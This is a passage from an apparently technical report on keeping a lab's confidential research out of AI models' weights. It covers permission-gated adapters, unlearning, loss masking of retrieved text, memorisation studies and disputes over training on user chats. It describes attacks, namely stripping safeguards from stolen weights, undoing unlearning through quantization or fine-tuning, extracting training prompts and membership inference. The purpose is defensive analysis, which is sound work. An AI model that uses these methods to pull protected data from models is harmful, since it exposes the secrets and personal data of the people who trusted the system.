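These are good results for a filter, but a low leakage rate doesn't mean the model lacks the information. Even after n tests without a leak, the true rate on similar questions could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 tests that is 0.1%, so a lab whose agents asked 10,000 questions a day could have ten leaks a day. An attacker would also keep trying questions unlike those in the test. If Chen's model has never trained on Alpha, no number of attempts will get the figure out of it.

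A thief who copied the model could leave out the adjustment, and the model would then presumably leak as often as it did without rules. Sun and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee, and they recommend using PERMIT in addition to existing access controls.

Their experiment also dealt with text in the prompt, not knowledge from training. PERMIT could help a research lab when permissions differ within a document. For example, Chen might be allowed to read all but one paragraph of a progress report, though splitting the report in two would be safer.

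Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, combine the two approaches. They train adapters for levels of disclosure instead of projects, so one adapter reveals everything and another masks personal details. Each request needs a secret token to use the fuller version, and anyone who steals the token gets the same access.

### Unlearning as revocation

If a lab has already trained everything into one set of weights, unlearning promises to take a document out again. The developer trains the model a little more, so that it behaves as if it had never seen the document but keeps its other knowledge. In a common form, this training minimises

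L = L_retain − λ L_forget

Here L_retain is the loss on documents the model should remember, L_forget is the loss on those it should forget, and λ sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. If this worked reliably, the lab could remove the withdrawn Alpha memo with little compute and wouldn't need separate parts.

The removed knowledge often comes back when someone compresses the model. To save memory, operators commonly use quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few values (16 in the 4-bit version). Suppose the permitted values are 0.01 apart and a weight is 0.0312. If unlearning changes it to 0.0309, both numbers round to 0.03 and the change disappears. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that when this happens to most of the weights, the compressed model is nearly the same as it would be without unlearning.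 According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), unlearning typically changes a weight in Llama 3.1 8B by about 1/800 of the gap between permitted values.

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how compression affects models that were supposed to forget a set of BBC news articles. The models kept about 13% of the knowledge on average before compression and about 54% after.

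Newer methods resist rounding better. *KUDA* (2026) reports that the forgetting it achieved largely survived 4-bit compression. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score for remaining unwanted knowledge rose by nine points after compression on news articles and didn't rise on books. In one of their tests, Wang and colleagues' method cut the compressed model's score for unwanted knowledge from 50.1 to 28.3, but the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8.

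Further training can restore the knowledge too. Roland and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a few examples quickly brought back abilities that unlearning had removed. GRAM's removal held up much better in their own comparison. Chen can't fine-tune the lab's model through a chat window, but a thief with the weights can, and the lab might accidentally undo its own unlearning the next time it trains the model on related work.

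After unlearning, the lab also can't prove to the partner who withdrew the memo that its contents are gone from the model. The lab can report that its tests no longer find them, but a better test might still recover them.

### How close each design comes to a document store

| Design | Ben leaves Alpha | A partner withdraws one Alpha memo |
|---|---|---|
| Document store with live permissions | loses access at his next request | delete the file and any notes made from it |
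| FlexOlmo | the system stops loading the Alpha expert for him | retrain the Alpha expert |
| Adapters | the system stops loading Alpha's adapters for him | retrain every adapter that learned from the memo |
| GRAM | the system switches off the Alpha module for him | retrain the module, and the shared weights for a complete removal |
| PERMIT, on a model trained on everything | change his permission level | the memo stays in the weights |
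| Unlearning | no help, because everyone shares the model | adjust the weights, with no guarantee |

For withdrawing a person's access, FlexOlmo and adapters work almost as well as a document store. An administrator changes one setting, and Ben's next answer no longer draws on Alpha. GRAM is nearly as good for skills and less certain for short secrets. PERMIT changes Ben's access just as quickly but only makes a leak less likely.

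None of them withdraws a document as well as a store does. But with FlexOlmo or adapters, the lab can switch Alpha off for everyone as a stopgap until the retraining is finished. This makes the memo unavailable immediately, and the team can still use the general model and retrieve Alpha's other files, whereas Microsoft's customers have to delete the whole tuned agent. The lab could shorten the wait by dividing Alpha's documents among several small adapters. Fleshman and colleagues found that total training time stayed about the same however they divided the data, while each adapter took less time to retrain. But with more adapters, more questions would need two at once, and adapters handle those questions worst.

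The audit trail also stays coarser. If the 30% figure leaked, the log would show only who had used the Alpha expert, probably everyone on the project.

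## Training on assistant transcripts: how retrieved secrets reach the weights

A lab that trains a model on its own assistant's logs can put Alpha's 30% figure into the model's weights, even if it keeps its documents in a store with live permission checks and never fine-tunes a model on the documents themselves.

Suppose Ben asks the assistant why a training run is going badly. The assistant retrieves an Alpha memo that Ben is allowed to read, which specifies a mixture with 30% code. His configuration file has 20%, so the assistant corrects it. Every permission check has worked. The system then logs the session, including Ben's question, the memo's text, the assistant's reasoning and the corrected file. Three months later, the lab trains its next assistant on a collection of successful sessions, and Chen starts using it.

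The lab has good reason to train on these sessions. They record how people and agents worked through real problems, including the wrong turns, so they may be its best written record of know-how. Labs already reuse such records for other purposes. For example, Anthropic's test of research judgment used 129 moments from real working sessions.

### What the loss mask leaves in

Developers who train models to search often exclude the retrieved text from the training loss. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to search Wikipedia while answering a question. The model reasons and writes a search query, the system inserts three passages, and the model continues, searching again if it needs to. A program scores the final answer, and reinforcement learning makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. The passages are in the same sequence as the model's own words, so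 unless they are excluded, training treats them as if the model had written them.

The correction is a loss mask. It gives each token an indicator Iₜ, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the search supplied it. Supervised training can use the same mask, as *MaskSearch* (2025) does. The loss is then

L(θ) = −Σₜ Iₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Jin and colleagues added the mask to make training more stable, not to keep secrets. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 43.1% on seven question sets when trained with the mask and 34.3% when trained without it.

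In a session of 10,000 tokens, for example, 6,000 might come from retrieved Alpha memos and 4,000 from the model, including 150 that restate the recipe for the training mixture. The mask excludes the 6,000 retrieved tokens but keeps the 150, which make up 3.75% of the unmasked tokens, compared with 1.5% of the whole session. Search-R1 also divides the sum over tokens by the number of unmasked tokens, so each of the 150 has 2.5 times the weight it would have without the mask.

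The 150 tokens needn't look like a summary of the memo. They include the corrected line the model wrote in Ben's configuration file and any follow-up search it wrote, such as "loss spikes at 30% code".

Some training methods leave in even more of the retrieved material. *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) masks the retrieved documents but trains the model on the relevant evidence it collects from them before answering. The prompt asks for complete information that "preserves the original wording without modification". Training on this evidence is sensible for public encyclopedia articles, because it teaches the model to pick out what matters. With Alpha memos, it would put copied passages back into the training text after the mask had removed them.

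### Whether the model remembers what it restates

The 150 tokens may do less harm than expected, as long as the memo stays in the training example. In the OpenAI study *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted invented secrets in supervised fine-tuning data. In one task the model rewrote rough emails, and the correct answer ended with a four-digit code. The researchers left the code in some inputs and removed it from others. The loss covered only the answer.

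When the input contained the code, the model learned to copy it and hardly memorised it. It often couldn't recall the code without the input, even after extensive repetition. When the researchers removed the code from the input but left it in the answer, the model could learn to recall it reliably.

The difference arises partly because a training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The model might give "30" a probability of 99% with the memo in its context and 1% without it, which would make the increase 99 times as large without the memo (0.99 versus 0.01). The smaller increase also mostly reinforces copying from the memo, which doesn't help Chen if she can't retrieve the memo.

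Deleting the restricted passages from logs before training, as a precaution, could therefore backfire if the lab keeps the model's answers. That would create the condition in which Schwarzschild and colleagues found the most memorisation. The same thing could happen by accident if software splits a long session and separates the answer from the memo, or if someone turns old sessions into question-and-answer pairs. A lab should either drop the whole session or keep the passages in the input and mask them from the loss.

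Keeping the retrieved passages in the training input doesn't solve the memorisation problem for conclusions the model has to work out. Schwarzschild and colleagues found strong memorisation even when the input contained the secret only in a heavily transformed form. In research, the valuable sentence is often an inference from several documents, such as "the gain came from the learning-rate schedule, not the batch size", so no single passage contains it for the model to copy.

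They measured weak memorisation with a score called exposure. If the true secret ranks r-th in probability among N candidates, then

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

The maximum exposure for a four-digit code is about 13.3. The lab could do the same with the 101 possible percentages of code, where the maximum is about 6.7. If 30% ranked fifth, its exposure would be 4.3. The model might never state the figure in an ordinary answer, but Chen could narrow it down to a few values.

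Exposure depended heavily on the rest of the training data. In one experiment with a model of 1.7 billion weights, codes that appeared only twice had clearly raised exposure when other codes appeared up to 64 times, but not when every code appeared twice. Codes that appeared near the end of training could have higher exposure than codes that appeared far more often earlier. A lab that plants a few test secrets and finds no leak could therefore be wrong to conclude that the real secrets in its transcripts are safe.

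*TRAP* (2026) reaches compatible conclusions from student essays, invented job applications and clinical case reports. Models memorised more when the training set was small, when training continued past the point of best performance on held-out data, and when the secret couldn't be derived from the rest of the record. Rare cases in a dataset of mostly easy ones were also at higher risk of being memorised. A few Alpha sessions among thousands of routine coding sessions might fit that description.

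Text that appears only in the input isn't entirely safe either. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tried to extract patients' names that appeared in hospital records but not in the answers the models learned to give. They prompted each model with the text before a name and the name's first letter. Fine-tuning raised the number of successful extractions from 25 to 91 in a model with 1 billion weights, although the 91 covered only 15 different names. In a related model with 8 billion weights, the number fell from 83 to 48. A name's frequency explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often they could extract it. These results are too mixed for a lab to rely on masking to keep memos out of the weights.

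### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning seems less likely to make a model memorise text, because it rewards any answer that works, not one fixed answer. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of using the same set of about 3,500 programming examples to train a small Gemini model. They counted an example as memorised if the model completed it almost word for word but a model that hadn't been trained on it did not.

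| Use of the examples | Memorised |
|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% |
| Training a separate reward model, which then scored the model's attempts | 0.9% |
| As prompts for reinforcement learning, 70 passes | under 0.5% |
| Direct training on preferences (two Gemma models) | 18.2% and 19.5% |

The reward model gives only a score for each attempt, which carries little information about the text behind it. Direct preference training skips the reward model and trains the model on the examples themselves, and it leaked about as much as ordinary fine-tuning. But the test measured only long near-copies, so it can't show that a short fact would stay hidden.

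Later work found that prompts from reinforcement learning do leak. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave models only the formatting that normally comes before a user's question. The models generated questions, many very close to ones from their training. One model trained with reinforcement learning reproduced some training questions word for word. That training had raised the probability of certain questions from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000. The researchers matched texts by meaning as well as wording, and estimate that comparing wording alone would have missed at least 90% of the extractable data.

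For a research lab, the questions can matter as much as the answers, because a question like "Why does the loss spike when we raise code above 30%?" reveals the project, the method and the problem. The attack requires control over the formatting, so it mainly threatens open models and stolen weights. Chen normally can't control the formatting through a chat window, though Barbero and colleagues cite work suggesting that users of closed models might be able to imitate it.

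They also trained a new model on about 930,000 examples extracted from an existing model. The new model matched one trained on the original data on most tests, but was clearly worse at following precise instructions. This is relevant to Google's internal coding models, and to any lab that uses a model trained on its secrets to produce training text for a public model. The public model may partly learn the original data, even if nobody copies a document.

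A lab might also let a teacher model read the restricted documents and guide a student model that can't. *Leaky Students* (2026) studied a similar arrangement, in which the teacher sees the reference answer and gives feedback on text the student writes. An attacker who had a candidate record could often infer from the student's new answers whether that record had been used in training. This reveals only whether the record was included, not its contents, but that may be enough to compromise a secret project. Masking the student's input wouldn't prevent this leak, because the student never sees the document.

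Secrets that reach the weights can also become easier to extract later. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) started with models that had already learned some Enron employees' email addresses. They used reinforcement learning to train them on 1,052 factual questions that contained no email addresses, then asked for 200 addresses that couldn't be guessed from the person's name.

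| Model | Addresses recalled before | Addresses recalled after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% |

The models never produced any of the 100 invented addresses used as a check, so they weren't just guessing more. DeepSeek-V3.1 also refused exactly as often as before. A lab that tested only for refusals and general ability wouldn't have noticed the change. The study covers one kind of data from one company, but it suggests that labs should repeat their leak tests after every round of training, including rounds that use only harmless data.

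Later training doesn't reliably erase secrets either. Pappu and colleagues found that between 43% and 47% of the examples a model had memorised in fine-tuning remained memorised after reinforcement learning on other data.

### What companies train on

Many AI companies train on their customers' conversations, depending on the type of account. Research led by Jennifer King found that six leading US companies feed users' inputs back into their models (Stanford University, 2025). The month before Stanford described this research, Anthropic changed its terms to let it train on people's chats with Claude unless they opted out. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that users can also opt out of having their ChatGPT conversations used to improve its models.

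Business customers get stronger promises. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on information from companies with enterprise contracts by default. Both still collect data about how these customers use their products. In June 2026 Anthropic changed the policy for its Fable model to let it retain customers' data, which it says it needs to detect misuse. Some customers responded by limiting which models their staff may use and for what.

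Text that a company retains could later be used for training. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, argue that AI companies have strong incentives to alter or get around their promises as their market power grows, because customers' knowledge would make their models more capable. This argument about incentives isn't evidence that any company has broken its promises.

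Coding tools can learn from less than a full transcript. In September 2025, Cursor, an AI code editor, described how it retrained its suggestion model using whether people accepted or rejected the suggestions. An acceptance carries little information by itself, but the suggestion may repeat part of the user's private code, and training makes accepted suggestions more likely. Pappu and colleagues' results suggest that the risk depends heavily on the training method, so a customer can learn very little about it from the statement "we learn from usage".

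All these terms limit what a supplier does with its customers' data. They don't cover a lab that builds its own models and already holds its employees' sessions, so the lab has to write its own rule for using those sessions. It also has to keep staff from using personal accounts for work, because if Ben pastes an Alpha memo into one at home, the consumer terms apply.

Prompts can leak without any training. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent popular AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique web address and login details as bait. Outsiders visited the addresses and used the logins, according to the security newsletter *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos reported signs of break-ins at providers and of marketplace companies reading customers' prompts without permission. So if a secret sent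 to an AI service turns up elsewhere, training is only one possible explanation.

### The Buckmaster and Mestre disputes

Two scientists publicly raised the possibility in autumn 2026. Tom Howarth reported both cases in *Science* on 20 October, and Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) summarises his article.

After OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a major mathematical problem, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether his own work had contributed. He and Levent Alpöge had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, extensively. OpenAI said it had investigated and ruled out any effect of the pair's recent Codex use on the model or its solution.

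The other case concerned an enzyme system that Anthropic said its Claude agents had discovered. The computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said his group had been working on this kind of system for years and had given Claude drafts of its unpublished papers. Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on user transcripts. It also said its biology team can't access them, according to The New York Times. CNN reported that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

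Neither researcher claimed to have proof. Similar results aren't strong evidence of a leak, because several groups often work on the same open problem from the same published papers. The denials are also hard to check. Since 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed it to train on chats unless the user opts out, so its statement rules out more than the terms do. But the terms don't show whether Anthropic actually trained on a given chat, and the permission wouldn't cover someone who had opted out or had a business account.

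An outside researcher probably can't establish whether the conversations were used in training by testing the model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tell whether a prompt was used in reinforcement learning by comparing the model's behaviour on it before and after the training. Given one prompt that was used and one that wasn't, the method ranks them correctly about 80% of the time. But it requires both sets of weights, which neither Buckmaster nor Mestre has, and an error rate of one in five is too high to support an accusation. An independent evaluator with access to the companies' training records could search them for the conversations instead.

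Howarth's article also describes how information could leak without a model memorising any text. A company could analyse many conversations together to see which problems scientists are working on, where they are stuck and who seems close to a breakthrough. In a field with a dozen specialists, a few people asking about the same unusual enzyme would stand out even with their names removed. A promise not to train on conversations may still permit such analysis. The article presents this as a possibility and does not claim that it explains either case.

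The same thing could happen inside the hypothetical lab. If the lab publishes a weekly summary of what its staff ask the assistant, Chen could learn from it that Alpha has spent a month on duplicated code.

### Leaving sessions out and deleting them

The simplest remedy is to leave out every session in which the assistant retrieved a restricted document. The retrieval log lists the documents, so a program can do this without analyzing the text. Suppose 700 of the lab's last 1,000 sessions used an Alpha or Beta file. The lab can then train only on the other 300, which are mostly about tasks like setting up computers and fixing routine errors. It loses the sessions that contained the research know-how it wanted.

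It could instead use a language model to filter out only those of the 700 sessions that reveal a secret. If 400 do and the filter catches 95% of them, 20 remain. In one of Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments, many codes could be extracted after appearing only four times, so 20 sessions that repeat the same figure could be enough to make that figure extractable.

Both methods can miss restricted information that people type. If Ben mentions the 30% figure in a session that retrieved only the handbook, the log will list no restricted source. The lab would have to treat his words as open only to the people in that session, as Liu's design for agent memory does.

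Deleting sessions quickly limits what a thief or a later training run can use, but how much it limits training depends on how often the lab trains. If the lab keeps sessions for 30 days and trains every week, each session goes into training several times before the lab deletes it. If it keeps them for seven days and trains every 30, about 23% of the sessions since the last run remain when training starts. Deleting a session also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. When the outside partner withdraws its Alpha memo, the lab has to find every session that quoted the memo and retrain every model that learned from one. It also has to search notes stored outside the weights, because an agent may have copied the fact into summaries and caches, as *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) warns.

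If the lab keeps a protected archive of sessions for investigators, the training system should have no access to it.

### Whose transcripts can share a model

A more precise remedy is to give each transcript the permissions of the documents behind it, then apply the rule that Copilot Tuning uses for documents. If D is the set of all documents that the assistant retrieved in the chosen sessions, and R(u) the set that person u may read, then u may use the trained model only if

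D ⊆ R(u)

Suppose each person's sessions have, over time, drawn on everything that person may read.

| Sessions used for training | Documents behind them | Who may use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's | handbook and Alpha (5) | Ana and Ben |
| Chen's | handbook and Beta (4) | Ana and Chen |
| Ben's and Chen's | all 7 | Ana |
| Ana's, Ben's and Chen's | all 7 | Ana |
| Everyone's handbook-only sessions | handbook (2) | Ana, Ben and Chen |

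Only Ana may use a model trained on all three people's sessions, even though Ben and Chen would have supplied much of the training data. Leaving out Ana's sessions doesn't help, because Ben's and Chen's sessions together cover all seven documents. In a larger lab, there may be nobody with access to every document, and then no one could use the pooled model.

The lab could train a separate model or adapter on each project's sessions. Ben's Alpha sessions would train the Alpha adapter, Chen's Beta sessions would train the Beta adapter, and the handbook sessions would train a general model for everyone. When Ben moves to Beta, he would lose access to the Alpha adapter, including whatever it learned from his own work. Ana's sessions that combined Alpha and Beta would fit neither adapter, though they may be the most useful for learning how the projects relate. Each project would also have few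 sessions to train on. *TRAP* found that small training sets increase memorisation, which doesn't matter when users are allowed to read the documents but makes a stolen adapter more valuable.

Differential privacy could in principle let one model learn from everyone. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) adapts it to reinforcement learning by limiting how much any one prompt can change the model, no matter how many times the model attempts that prompt. But a project's secrets recur across sessions, so protecting each prompt separately, like protecting each document separately, does little to protect the project as a whole.

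Instead of training the assistant on the text of restricted sessions, the lab could use them to train a reward model. The assistant would then practise on public or invented tasks while the reward model scored its attempts. Pappu and colleagues' figures suggest that far less of the sessions' text would reach the assistant this way. The assistant might still learn some of the judgment in the sessions, since a score can favour a well-designed experiment without describing Alpha's. But a reward model trained on Alpha would give higher scores to mixtures with 30% code, and over many attempts the assistant could learn to prefer them. The lab would have to check for this before giving the assistant to Chen.

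The lab could test for this with the invented phrases it already plants in restricted files to check permissions. If a newly trained model produces one of these phrases without access to the files, the phrase has reached the weights through transcripts. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by a different one, to distinguish recall from copying. The phrases should also appear at different points in the training data and in different numbers. A clean result would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the lab can plant a phrase in a memo far more easily than it can imitate a conclusion that took Ben's team six months to reach.
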